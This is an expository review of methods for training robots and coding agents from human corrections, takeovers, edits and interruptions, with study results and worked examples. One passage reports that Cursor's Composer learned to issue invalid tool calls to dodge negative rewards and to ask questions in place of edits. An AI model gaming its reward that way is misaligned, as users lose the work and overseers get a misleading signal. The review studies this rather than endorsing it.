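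ASkDAgger (Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues, 2025) gets more out of each question by showing the teacher the action the robot plans to take. If the plan is good, the teacher approves it and it becomes a training example with no further work. If it is wrong, the teacher supplies the right action and may also relabel the plan as a correct way to reach some other goal. The algorithm can use the answers to track how often the learner fails at each level of uncertainty, and adjust its threshold for asking to catch, say, 90% of failures.

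Using the robot's uncertainty to select what people review after a run can also save time. In *VR-DAgger* (2026), the supervisor watches only two-second clips in which the robot was uncertain, then takes over from a point where it needs help. Collecting a correction this way took 9.7 to 12.5 seconds on average across three tasks, compared with 17.4 to 20.5 seconds when the supervisor watched whole runs. Corrections from clips took only 0.7 to 2.3 seconds longer to collect than full demonstrations.

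All these methods assume the learner is uncertain when it is about to fail, so a confident error triggers no question. If most date bugs in the agent's training data were in display code, the agent may edit the display file at turn 10 without any sign of doubt. An ensemble won't necessarily help, because its copies can learn the same wrong habit from the same data.

The developer's answers won't reveal the errors the agent makes confidently either. Suppose 100 runs contain 3,000 turns, of which 100 are wrong, and the agent asks for help at the 300 turns where it is uncertain, which include 80 of the wrong ones. The developer answers 300 questions, corrects 80 errors and learns nothing about the other 20. ASkDAgger therefore also selects some turns at random, regardless of uncertainty. But asking at a random 5% of the remaining 2,700 turns would add 135 questions and find only one confident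 error on average, with a 36% chance of finding none.

A trigger that doesn't depend on the learner's confidence can catch some of these errors. *TubeDAgger* (Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues, 2025) uses the expert's runs to calculate a "tube" of situations the expert is likely to pass through, and calls the expert when the learner gets too close to its edge. In simulations, this needed fewer switches of control than LazyDAgger or EnsembleDAgger. However, if the tube is too narrow, the expert does nearly everything and the method turns into behaviour cloning, and if it is too wide, training stops before the policy is good enough. The force-aware method for real robots calls for help when the measured contact forces differ from the predicted ones, so that one person can supervise several machines.

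For a coding agent, similar triggers could be a test that starts failing or an edit to a file far from the reported bug. They would catch the wrong edit at turn 10 only if the project had a test for it, or if someone had already identified the relevant files.

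## Corrections for language models: expert continuations and user edits

Even if no trigger catches the wrong edit at turn 10, the developer can restore the file with one command. But the transcript, which the agent reads before every turn, still contains the edit and the reasoning behind it, and both influence what the agent does next.

Lauffer and colleagues measured how far this takes a student from its expert. They collected 50 runs each from the expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and two students trained to imitate it, on ten bug-fixing problems. A separate network converted the transcript at each turn into 4,096 numbers. They then compared the students' transcripts with the expert's using the Fréchet distance, which grows as two sets of points differ more in their centre or spread. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose steeply until turn 30 and then kept rising more slowly. Random subsets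 of the expert's runs stayed close to each other, so the growing length of the transcripts doesn't explain the rise. But a transcript can differ from the expert's without being worse, and the late turns probably over-represent runs where the student got stuck, because successful runs end sooner.

### On-policy expert corrections

Lauffer and colleagues' remedy is to let a stronger model take over partway through the student's run, and they call the results on-policy expert corrections. Because the stronger model finishes the task, each correction is really a demonstration that starts from the point the student had reached.

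1. Draw a switch turn at random between 0 and 30.
2. Let the student work until that turn. If it submits a patch earlier, discard the run.
3. Rewrite the transcript in the expert model's format and let the expert finish.
4. Run the project's tests and keep the run only if they all pass.
5. Remove runs that contain long repetitions.
6. Train the student on the expert's turns. The student's own turns stay in the input, but the loss skips them, which is called masking.

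Having the expert finish the run produces a result that can be tested, whereas DAgger would collect one expert action in each situation, and no test can show whether a single action was right. Training also takes less compute, because the expert's turns share one transcript that the model can process in a single pass. However, DAgger's theoretical guarantee no longer applies, because the expert determines every situation after taking over.

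The main student had 32 billion parameters and had already trained on 2,000 of Claude's demonstrations. The researchers tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues with hidden tests.

| Further training | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 full demonstrations | 36.0% |
| 961 corrections and 961 demonstrations | 39.0% |
| 961 corrections and 2,000 demonstrations | 40.0% |
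| Corrections without masking | 31.8% |
| Corrections without the repetition filter | 36.4% |

With 500 issues, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so the smaller mixture's 3-point lead over 3,000 demonstrations could be due to chance. Its lead over 2,000 demonstrations, a set about the same size as the mixture, was 4.6 points. The counts also leave out the expert work wasted on runs that failed their tests. In the main batch, 62.3% of runs passed, but only 12% did in a later batch of harder problems.

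The loss of 8 points without masking is much harder to explain by chance. If the agent edits the wrong file at turn 10, the expert undoes the edit at turn 14, and the final patch passes, the run counts as a success. Without masking, the student would learn to make the wrong edit as well as to undo it. Training the 32-billion-parameter student on its own successful runs also made it much worse.

The repetition filter removes runs in which an agent keeps reading the same files. It looks for three consecutive identical actions or at least 20 consecutive file-reading commands. Only 3.6% of the runs met either criterion, but keeping them lowered performance by 3.6 points. The tests hadn't excluded these runs because some problems are so easy that an agent can solve them despite looping.

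Masking doesn't fully solve this problem, because the expert can continue the student's loop. In the run that Lauffer and colleagues print, the student opened the faulty file on its fourth turn, then paged through the same few files 50 lines at a time without recognising the bug. The expert's first two turns read the next two pages, and both would count as expert turns in training. The filter should have removed this run under its stated rule, since the run has well over 20 file views in a row. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) describes a similar effect, in which a teacher model that reads a repetition loop predicts more repetition and gives the student no guidance.

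To find out when the expert should take over, the researchers sorted the runs by switch turn and trained separately on 372 from each group, plus 372 demonstrations. The student solved 31.0% of the issues after training on switches at turns 0 to 6, 32.4% for turns 7 to 15 and 32.6% for turns 16 to 30. They conclude that later switching helps more. That would fit the growing gap between student and expert, but the groups differ by at most eight issues out of 500. Late switches can also waste more of the expert's work. In *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), a teacher model resumed wrong attempts at mathematics problems, and the longer the attempt, the less often the teacher reached the right answer.

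### How long the expert should stay

An expert who finishes every run may do a lot of work that the student doesn't need. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) varied how many turns the expert stayed in control and counted its entire cost, including discarded runs. On 70 command-line tasks, the model trained on three-turn continuations beat the best model trained on demonstrations alone by 5.4 points (95% interval 0.4 to 10.4) and cost 83% less. Letting the expert continue to the end did not clearly improve the score further. Stopping it after one turn lowered the score by 7.8 points, and three turns cost only 11% more than one.

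A single turn from the teacher is poor value because much of the price is for reading. The teacher has to process the student's whole transcript before writing its first command, but providers charge far less to process the same text again on the next turn. A developer's effort probably divides in a similar way, since writing two more commands adds little work once they have read the log up to turn 10.

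The right length for a continuation depends on the task. Two turns were enough for question answering with a search tool. In a simulated household, five turns scored 1.8 points below full continuations, a difference within the noise. Discarding failed continuations had no clear effect on accuracy on these two tasks. Calling the teacher only for runs in which the student had failed saved more, cutting the teacher's cost by 30% on one task and 42% on the other, with a clear but small loss of accuracy on question answering of about half a point.

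### On-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation, the teacher writes nothing. The student produces a whole attempt, and for each token (a word or part of a word) the teacher calculates how probable it would have made that token after the same text. Training minimises the reverse KL divergence,

Σ π_student(a | s) · ln[π_student(a | s) / π_teacher(a | s)],

where the sum runs over the possible tokens a. In practice, each token the student wrote gets the score ln π_teacher − ln π_student. If the student gave the file name "display" a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the score is −2.3 and training makes the name less likely. If the teacher gives it 0.8, the score is +0.5.

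*Pass the Baton* (2026) describes the method as standard in the later stages of training language models. Human experts can't use it because, although they can write the right command, they can't give a probability for every token of a wrong one. These probabilities aren't available from many commercial models either.

The teacher's probabilities depend on text that may already be wrong. After twelve turns about the display code, even a good model may assign a high probability to another turn about it. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) reports an experiment in which a capable student trained only on problems it was failing. Its divergence from the teacher shrank during training, but its accuracy on new problems also fell.

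How much this matters depends on how reliable the teacher is when it continues the student's text. In *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026), students learned best when the teacher had written the earlier turns, and less well when a larger or stronger model had written them. On search tasks, where the teacher stayed reliable after the student's turns, ordinary on-policy distillation already worked well. *Collect for Coverage, Replay with Evidence* (2026) has the student start some runs and the teacher finish them. The teacher was more often uncertain near the point where it took over.

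*When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) found that collecting the student's attempts once, before training, is often better than generating new ones throughout training. This is encouraging for expert corrections, where the student's part of each run also goes out of date as soon as training changes the student.

### Labelling every turn

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the original DAgger. It mixes the student's and teacher's turns at random, and the teacher labels every turn. The teacher's share of the turns is 100% in the first round, 80% in the second and 60% in each of the remaining three. Each round has 512 runs, after which the student trains on the labels from every run that ended in a valid patch. In a variant, the student acts alone for up to 40 turns before the teacher finishes the run, and the teacher still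 labels the student's turns.

The student models had 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a coding model with 30 billion. One baseline was supervised fine-tuning on 684 successful runs by the teacher, and another was on-policy distillation. The reinforcement-learning baseline, GRPO, has the student attempt each task eight times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average on the tests.

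| Training | Solved, 4B student | Solved, 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Student and teacher mixed turn by turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The turn-by-turn mixture beat the strongest baseline by 3.9 percentage points with the smaller student and 3.6 with the larger. These leads amount to 18 and 17 issues out of the 466 in SWE-bench Verified that the researchers could run. Neither lead is conclusive alone, but the methods ranked in the same order at both sizes. The comparison with reinforcement learning is weaker because that baseline trained on only 293 tasks, while the others used 2,338.

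Li and colleagues also used reverse KL divergence to measure how much the smaller student disagreed with the teacher in situations the student had reached by itself. With supervised fine-tuning, the divergence fell from 0.27 to 0.10 but rose again to 0.126 later in training. With both kinds of mixed control, it stayed near 0.10, as one would expect if the labels covered the student's own mistakes.

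But the turn-by-turn mixture covers only short mistakes. When the teacher takes 60% of the turns, the chance that the student acts five times in a row is 0.4⁵, or about 1%, so the student almost never spends 29 turns in the wrong files. This mixture still did better than the variant with long openings by the student. Perhaps the teacher gives better labels when it has written most of the transcript, as the prefix-replay results suggest.

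A human could hardly supply labels on this scale, because five rounds of 512 runs, at 30 turns each, would take about 77,000 commands. Like the results for expert corrections, these scores compare ways of training small models and don't show what current coding agents can do.

### Inferring a preference from edits

Users provide another kind of correction, unprompted, when they edit an assistant's output for their own use. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to use these edits without training the model. Its framework, PRELUDE, assumes that each edit reflects a preference that can be put into words. Its algorithm, CIPHER, uses a language model to describe that preference, such as "bullet points, brief", and stores the description with a numerical summary of the request. When a new request arrives, CIPHER finds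 the most similar earlier ones, merges their preferences and adds the result to the prompt. Users can read and correct the stored preferences.

The tests used GPT-4 as a simulated user whose hidden preferences depended on the type of document. Over 200 requests, the best versions of CIPHER reduced the amount of editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. These reductions were 37% and 78% as large, respectively, as those from an assistant that knew the true preferences. Inferring a single preference for all types of document made the summaries worse than no learning. When three people edited summaries to fit a stated preference, they changed about twice as much of CIPHER's text as of the text from the assistant that knew the preference.

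When the user barely changes an output, CIPHER keeps the preference it used to generate that output, in effect treating a missing edit as approval. If it instead prompted the language model to infer a preference from such a small edit, the model would output that the user has none.

### One edit, three kinds of feedback

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) analyses three ways to train on the same edit. The edited text can serve as a demonstration to copy, or as the preferred text in a comparison with the original draft. The number of changes can also serve as a penalty, which a model learns to predict and reinforcement learning then reduces.

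Their main assumption concerns how users edit. For a request x, let q(y′ | x, y) be the probability that a user turns draft y into y′, and let π* be the ideal policy. The *balance equation* requires

q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π*(y′ | x) / π*(y | x).

Suppose the ideal assistant would write a particular short email four times as often as a particular long one. Users must then be four times as likely to edit the long email into the short one as to do the reverse. Under this condition, pairs of drafts and edits follow the standard model of preference comparisons. The analysis of the first two methods also assumes that users have a probability of at least γ of turning any draft directly into the best response, and all the results require a model that can represent the ideal policy.

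Copying the edits then leaves an error that more data can't remove. This error is proportional to (1 − γ) times the original model's distance from the ideal, because the model learns to copy text that users have only partly fixed. Learning from preferences avoids this error, but it needs many more edits if the drafts and edits cover the possible responses poorly. Learning from cost works best when the cost is simple to predict and the original drafts include good responses fairly often. Misra and colleagues didn't test the cost method because their version of it is impractical to compute.

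For the other two methods, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on edits by a simulated user. This user was either thorough, fixing everything that conflicted with its preferences, or partial, fixing only a random selection of those conflicts. The table shows how much the thorough user then had to edit, as a fraction of the draft's length.

| Training | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
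|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Edits as demonstrations | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Edits as preferences | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both in one loss | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the three trained models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Copying partial edits hardly improved the summaries, as the theory predicts. But the theory doesn't explain why learning from preferences made the summaries worse when the edits were thorough. One possible cause is that models trained this way tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit, even though the researchers cut off the repetitions before scoring. Combining both signals in one loss worked very well for summaries but did almost nothing for emails with partial edits. Choosing among the trained models according to how much the user edited their outputs was the safest option by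 a small margin. No human edited anything in these experiments, so they can't show whether real users satisfy the balance equation.

### When edits mislead

Developers often don't supply a corrected version of the AI's code. *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (2026), an analysis of 53,600 edits, found that developers abandoned 31% of the AI's completions within 15 minutes. They mostly kept the code nearly intact or removed it. A deletion shows that something was wrong but gives the model nothing to copy. Code can also be missing from a commit without the developer having rejected it. In the sessions Baumann and colleagues collected, the agent itself had rewritten some of the code that was never committed.

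Code that nobody changes is also ambiguous. *Will It Survive?* (2026), a study of agents' code in open-source projects, points out that such code may work or may have defects that nobody has found yet. If the agent's date fix passes the tests but fails in leap years, the developer may leave it unchanged until February, and CIPHER's rule would treat it as approved until then.

The size of an edit is a poor measure of how serious a mistake was. Correcting a date that is a day off may change only one character, while deleting a long, harmless comment could change a hundred times as many.

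Many edits aren't corrections. In the study of 53,600 edits, 56% of the snapshots changed what the code did, for example by adding new methods, while 14% improved its quality and 10% adapted it to the developer's intent. If the developer repairs the parser, renames two variables to suit their taste and adds support for time zones, a model trained on the result may start renaming variables and adding features without being asked.

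*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases for written feedback, and its test could apply to edits too. If every acceptable answer to the original request would need the change, as with the parser, the change becomes part of the model's default behaviour. An optional change, such as the variable names, trains a second component that decides when a similar refinement is appropriate. A new request, such as the time zones, trains neither the default behaviour nor the second component. However, the model itself sorts the feedback, so it can misclassify one user's taste as a requirement.

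When edits determine a reward, a model can also learn to avoid them. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its Composer model on the behaviour of live users. According to Daily Dose of Data Science, the signals include whether an edit stays in the codebase and whether the user's next message sounds dissatisfied. Composer learned to issue invalid tool calls, which let it avoid negative rewards, and to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor argues that such tricks are more likely to be caught in live use than in a simulation, because real users notice when their work doesn't get done. But a question leaves no edit for the developer to revert, so a reward based on surviving edits can favour asking even when the agent should have acted.

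## Stopping the system or taking over while it acts

A developer who watches the agent live can correct it before it produces a patch. They can stop it at turn 12, while it is testing the wrong file, and finish the job themselves. In robotics, the standard procedure for learning from such takeovers is HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), which dates from 2019.

### What a takeover gives the learner

HG-DAgger starts with a policy cloned from demonstrations. A person watches it run, takes control whenever they think it necessary and hands control back afterwards. Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BlenDAgger*, write this as

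action = g · (human's action) + (1 − g) · (policy's action),

where g is 1 while the person is in control and 0 otherwise. After each round, the system adds the person's actions to the dataset and retrains on all the data, as in DAgger, but the person acts only where they see a need.

A run with a takeover records the person's corrective actions, when they stepped in and when they let the system continue. HG-DAgger trains its policy only on the actions. Takeovers usually make up a small part of the data, so many later methods give them extra weight in training. In their simulations, Smith and colleagues drew half of all training samples from takeovers. If takeovers account for 10% of the recorded steps, each of those steps counts nine times as much as a step outside a takeover.

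RLIF (reinforcement learning via intervention feedback) uses the moment of takeover instead. It gives a negative reward to the steps just before the takeover and leaves the learner to find something better by trial and error, so the person's own actions needn't be good. Reinforcement learning passes a share of each step's value back to the step before it. If that share is 90% and a takeover at turn 12 gives turn 11 a reward of −1, turn 10 gets −0.9 for the wrong edit, but turn 9 also gets −0.81 for a harmless search. The search regains its value only if similar searches in other runs lead to no takeover. In *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, Bıyık objects that a uniform penalty ignores how the person corrected the robot and what they wanted.

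A method by Spencer and colleagues also learns from the stretches without a takeover. It constrains the learner's value estimates to stay above an acceptability threshold while the person lets the system continue, and to fall below it just before they step in. This is more cautious than copying those stretches, because the system's actions in them may be acceptable without being the best. The method would still misjudge turn 10, because the developer let the wrong edit pass.

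Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, drew preference comparisons from the periods before and after a person takes over from a robot. For the period before the takeover, they assumed that each situation was better than the next, because the person was growing less satisfied. For the period after it, they compared the person's path with the robot's planned path at 30 matched points and assumed that the person's was better at each. They trained value functions to agree with these comparisons, using 876 corrections of a robot arm.

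Comparisons from after the takeover were best for inferring the person's goal. Comparisons from before it were best for predicting when the person would step in, with an average error of about 0.9 seconds compared with 1.2. A variant assumed that things improve up to some point and then get worse. That fits the date bug better, since the first nine turns were useful searching, but it predicted the robot corrections less well. So far the values have been used only to make predictions, not to train a robot's behaviour.

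### What people do when they supervise

Researchers often develop these methods with simulated people, who step in as soon as an action is bad and may then act almost perfectly. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) compared this with how real people behave. Eight participants, all able to control robots remotely, supervised a simulated arm as it learned three tasks. This produced about 200,000 recorded steps, about 40,000 of them under human control. To score the actions, the researchers trained a strong reference policy for each task and estimated how far each action left the robot from its goal.

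The participants mostly stepped in when progress stalled. When they took over, the robot's current action was about as good as at other times, but its recent progress had been slower. In held-out data, a rule based on recent progress identified 61% of the takeovers, while a rule based on the current action identified 45%. However, only 17.5% of the progress rule's alarms were correct, so stalled progress explains only part of the decision. The participants' task was to step in when the robot was failing or making too little progress, which may have encouraged this pattern.

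Their corrective actions were worse than their demonstrations, as measured by the number of steps left to the goal after the person's action divided by the number left after the best action. This ratio averaged 1.91 for demonstrations and 3.16 for takeovers. In 30% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from the goal than when the person stepped in.

People also tended to use a different strategy from the learner's. For example, a participant might grasp an object from the right while the policy was learning to grasp it from the left. Both succeeded about 70% to 80% of the time, but the reference policy rated the learner's final actions at least as highly as people's in the same situations. This makes the score of 3.16 less certain, because a reference policy trained on few right-side grasps may underrate a good one.

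When people step in also depends on what they expect from the system. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 participants watched a robot put shapes into holes of matching colours. Without correction, the robot would have succeeded in either 25% or 75% of its 64 trials. People corrected the competent robot earlier, with 14% to 16% of its path still to go, compared with 4% to 5% for the weak one. They also corrected 9.8% of the competent robot's trials that would have succeeded, compared with 2.0% for the weak robot. The researchers suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give a weak one the benefit of the doubt.

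The study also varied how clearly the robot's movements revealed its goal. Some paths were direct, some exaggerated the direction of the target, and some headed for the wrong hole first. The earlier corrections of the competent robot appeared with direct and exaggerated paths but not with misleading ones. Exaggerated movements didn't make people better at predicting failure.

A developer's threshold for stopping an agent may shift in the same way when a better model replaces the old one. Takeovers from before and after the upgrade would then reflect different thresholds, but a reward model trained on both would treat them as equivalent.

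### Timing as evidence of the goal

The timing of a takeover can help a learner work out why it happened. Suppose the developer objects either to the agent's edit of the display file or to its slow searching, and both are equally likely. Suppose also that 60% of people with the first complaint would stop the agent within two turns of the edit, but only 10% of people with the second would. A stop at turn 12 then raises the probability of the first complaint from 50% to 86%.

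*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) tested this idea on data from 120 people doing the same shape-sorting task. A model learned how likely a correction was at each moment, given the robot's path and a possible goal. The researchers combined this timing estimate with where the person first held the arm and which way they pushed it. For corrections in the first 90% of the robot's path, the combination identified the goal better than timing or position alone.

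Timing stopped helping once the person had finished the correction, because most people let go of the arm close to the goal. It even made the early guesses worse when the data included corrections made near the end of the path. Only 876 of the participants' 3,585 corrections came in the first 90% of the path, and those are the ones Wang and Fitzgerald later used. So timing is most useful when people step in early, which they seldom did in this study.

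A coding agent stands to learn more from when a developer intervenes, because the first command after a takeover often reveals little about the developer's goal. A developer who starts by listing the changed files could be about to undo the edit or commit it. However, no study here tested timing on coding agents. A developer who was away from the screen may also stop the agent long after the turn that bothered them.

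### When nobody steps in

When a person doesn't take over during a run, they may have approved of what the system did, but they may also have been looking elsewhere or unable to see the fault. The shape-sorting study gives some idea of how reliably the lack of a takeover indicates approval when people pay attention, but its figures need careful interpretation.

The paper reports that participants missed 11.3% of the weak robot's failures and only 2.8% of the competent robot's. This doesn't fit the number of trials. The weak robot planned to fail in 48 of 64, so missing 11.3% would leave about five failures among 21 uncorrected trials, or 26%. The paper gives that share as 4.1%. If somebody swapped the two measures, the numbers fit for both robots:

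| | Weak robot | Competent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Planned failures | 75% | 25% |
| Failures that people missed | 4.1% | 7.1% |
| Share of uncorrected trials that were failures | 11.3% | 2.8% |

On this reading, people missed a larger share of the competent robot's failures, the opposite of what the paper concludes. Silence was still stronger evidence of success with the competent robot, mainly because that robot failed less often.

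These are good conditions for interpreting silence. Participants could see whether a shape was heading for the right hole, and they believed the robot was learning from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded. If they had looked away during half of the trials, about 16% of the competent robot's uncorrected trials would have been failures instead of 2.8%. Even close watching doesn't reveal a hidden fault like the leap-year bug.

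Training on uncorrected behaviour can therefore do harm. On their two real-world tasks, Smith and colleagues found that including the stretches where the operator had let the robot continue made the policy worse. They replaced those stretches with the original demonstrations. A developer with an independent check can be less strict about excluding such behaviour, for example by keeping an uninterrupted run only when its patch passes the tests.

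### Why copying takeovers can make a policy worse

Behaviour cloning treats every corrective action as the right answer, so the learner copies the person's clumsy actions too. If the person follows a different strategy from the learner's, the learner may end up with parts of two strategies that don't work together. For example, a coding agent might be halfway through replacing a project's date library when the developer takes over and patches the old one. Either plan could work alone, but an agent that learns to start the first and finish the second will leave the project broken.

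Takeovers are still useful, because even a clumsy rescue usually leads somewhere the learner wouldn't reach by random exploration. Q-OIL therefore adds a small bonus to the reward for each step under human control, and reinforcement learning determines how much of the person's behaviour to keep. A light copying term also gives the learner some direction early on.

A simple bonus for steps under human control would backfire, because reinforcement learning would also credit it to the mistake that prompted the takeover. Suppose each of these steps earns 0.5, a working fix earns 1, and each turn's value again includes 90% of the next turn's value. The agent makes the wrong edit at turn 10, and the developer controls turns 12 through 16. The five bonuses then add about 1.7 to the value of the wrong edit, more than a working fix earns.

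Q-OIL avoids this by keeping two value functions:

task value = reward + γ · (next task value)

optimistic value = reward + bonus + γ · (next task value),

where γ is the inherited share, 0.9 in the example. The policy learns from the optimistic value, so it still benefits from the bonus. But both formulas look ahead using the task value, which contains no bonuses, so the wrong edit gains nothing from the rescue. The next task value also assumes that the learner itself will act from then on. This prevents a good rescue from making the mistake look harmless. As takeovers become rarer, the bonus has less and less influence.

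Four participants then supervised a simulated robot on two tasks with six methods. Q-OIL did best. HG-DAgger learned something but copied the participants' poor actions, and RLIF didn't learn the tasks within the allowed number of steps. On a real two-armed robot, Q-OIL put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 15 of 30 attempts. A method that combined copying with reinforcement learning never succeeded, although people took over 36 times during its training and only 17 times during Q-OIL's. Q-OIL poured coffee beans successfully in 7 of 10 attempts, and the other method did so in 3 of 10.

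The advantage depends on how good the person is. With simulated experts who always succeeded, HG-DAgger did about as well as the better methods. Results favoured HG-DAgger when the simulated person reacted to single bad actions. When the simulated person reacted to stalled progress instead, the six methods ranked in the same order as with real participants. A comparison of takeover methods is therefore weak evidence about real supervisors unless its simulated people behave like them.

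### Changing what people do during a takeover

Training can make better use of poor takeovers, but operators can also learn to give better ones. In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave their operators two rules. They had to return the robot to a situation it knew before completing the current subtask, and they had to end the run after the takeover. Otherwise, the data for later subtasks would come from situations that the human and the robot had created together, which the robot may never face alone. For the date bug, the developer would restore the display file, open the parser, fix it and end the run.

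Going back to an earlier position is often easier for a robot to learn than repairing a bad one, and it lets the robot try again. Suppose a robot completes a subtask in half of its attempts and can return to a good starting point after 90% of failures. With three attempts, its chance of success rises from 50% to 83%. For a chain of five such subtasks, the chance of completing them all rises from 3% to about 38%.

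Ordinary robot data contain few recoveries. In a sample from DROID, a widely used robot dataset, only 3.7% of episodes included one. Operators who followed the usual HG-DAgger procedure also seldom went back before correcting. To help operators do so, Hu and colleagues overlaid the camera image with a map of where the robot's grippers had been in successful demonstrations.

With five hours of data, their robot hung a shirt on a hanger and put it on a rack in 78.3% of 60 attempts. Another laboratory's system had reached 75% with 89 hours of demonstrations. The paper presents this as a tenfold saving, but the two systems had different hardware and policies. In a fairer comparison within their own laboratory, takeovers needed at most half as much data as full demonstrations. The researchers ran this comparison on real robots only for the shirt task, because collecting so many demonstrations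 for the other tasks would have cost too much. The data budget also excludes runs that the robot finished without help, even though somebody had to watch them.

Successful runs contained more recoveries in later rounds of training, when the success rate was also higher. This fits the idea that retrying helps, but the later policies had also trained on more data, so the higher success rate can't be attributed to retrying alone.

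BlenDAgger changes how much control the operator gets. Instead of switching fully from robot to human, it mixes their actions:

action = (1 − α) · (human's action) + α · (policy's action).

The policy's share of the blended action, α, falls when its action disagrees with the operator's, when the robot is in an unfamiliar situation, or when the operator pushes hard. This share averaged about one half. The policy then trains on the blended action. Two of the researchers acted as expert operators for five rounds of takeovers on each task.

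| Task | Success with HG-DAgger | Success with BlenDAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Scooping almonds (real robot) | 15% | 50% |
| Stowing a can in a cupboard (real robot) | 40% | 70% |
| Preparing coffee (simulated) | 19% | 27% |
| Thawing food in a microwave (simulated) | 5% | 12% |

On an easier simulated task, both methods reached about 90%. Each result on the real robot comes from 20 attempts, so the gaps of 35 and 30 points are only about two to two and a half times their standard errors.

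Fourteen novices also tried both methods on the real robot. They finished faster and spent fewer steps in control with BlenDAgger, though there was no clear difference in how demanding they found the two methods. Policies trained on their BlenDAgger data did better than those trained on their HG-DAgger data in three of four comparisons, but the gains were smaller than with the experts' data. The almond-scooping policy's success rate fell to zero in both rounds when it was trained on the novices' HG-DAgger takeovers. This is the clearest sign in these studies that copying takeovers can be worse than collecting none.

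The exact formula for α seems to matter less for learning than blending itself. In simulation, a fixed half-and-half mix reached 15% on the coffee task after three rounds, compared with 5% for HG-DAgger and 27% for the full formula. But the fixed mix took 1.15 seconds to follow the operator's direction, compared with 0.20 seconds for the full formula. That delay would be dangerous if the operator were trying to prevent a collision.

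In *Online Imitation Learning for Manipulation via Decaying Relative Correction through Teleoperation*, Pan, Cheng and Hughes (2025) let the operator correct the robot's movements without taking over. The robot adds each correction to its own movements, and the effect fades over the next steps. On two tasks, operators needed to give input in about 30% fewer steps than when they took over completely.

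Neither approach carries over directly to a coding agent, because two commands can't be averaged. The nearest equivalent is for the developer to interrupt with a short message, such as "the dates are wrong before they reach this file", and let the agent continue. This takes less work than taking over, but it gives the agent no expert actions to copy.

### How often people stop deployed agents

By default, Claude Code asks users for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Users accept 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which warns that people stop reading them closely over time. The figure alone can't show how closely people read. If 93% of the requests are fine, a careful user and a user who rejects 7% at random will both approve 93%, but the second will catch only 7% of the bad ones.

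Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses data from late 2025 and early 2026 to compare how new and experienced users supervise an agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch for trouble.

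The figures fit that explanation but don't establish it. People who reach 750 sessions may have worked differently from the start. Interruptions could also rise without any change in attention, because users who have turned off approval requests can no longer reject a command and have to interrupt instead. Most importantly, nobody counted the faults that users missed, so we can't tell whether interrupting 9% of turns is enough. That rate would be reassuring if 10% of turns needed stopping, but if 30% did, users would be missing most of them.

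The same report also shows why treating every interruption as a penalty would be a mistake. Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by their apparent cause:

- In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction.
- In 17%, the agent was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much.
- In 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone.
- In another 7%, the user wanted to take the next step personally, such as testing or deploying the code.
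- In 5%, the user changed the requirements.

At least 19% of the interruptions therefore had little to do with bad work. A learner that treated every interruption as a negative reward would learn to avoid good actions, such as finishing a change just before the user wanted to test it. Asking users for a one-word reason each time they interrupt would remove much of this noise but make interrupting slightly more work.

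### Signs that supervision is failing

Late takeovers teach the agent the wrong lesson. If the developer stops the agent at turn 25 instead of turn 12, the corrective actions show how to clean up a large mess, and little of the penalty on the preceding turns reaches the wrong edit at turn 10. If each turn inherits 90% of the next turn's penalty, the edit gets −0.23 instead of −0.9. A team can check for this by marking the first wrong turn in a sample of interrupted runs and measuring how long the person took to react. If the delay is often long, the training data should include the point where the run first went wrong, and it may be better for the developer to go back and correct that turn.

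Falling vigilance is harder to detect, because fewer takeovers can mean either a better agent or a less attentive person. Between August and December 2025, average interventions per session among Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, so improvement probably explains at least part of the drop. A team that doesn't measure success rates can plant known faults in a disposable copy of the project and count how many the developer catches.

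Short studies are unlikely to reveal a loss of attention. In the shape-sorting experiment, people missed fewer failures in the second half of the session than in the first. But they spent only about an hour with the robot, and it failed often enough to give them constant practice. A developer whose agent makes one serious mistake a month has much less reason to keep watching.

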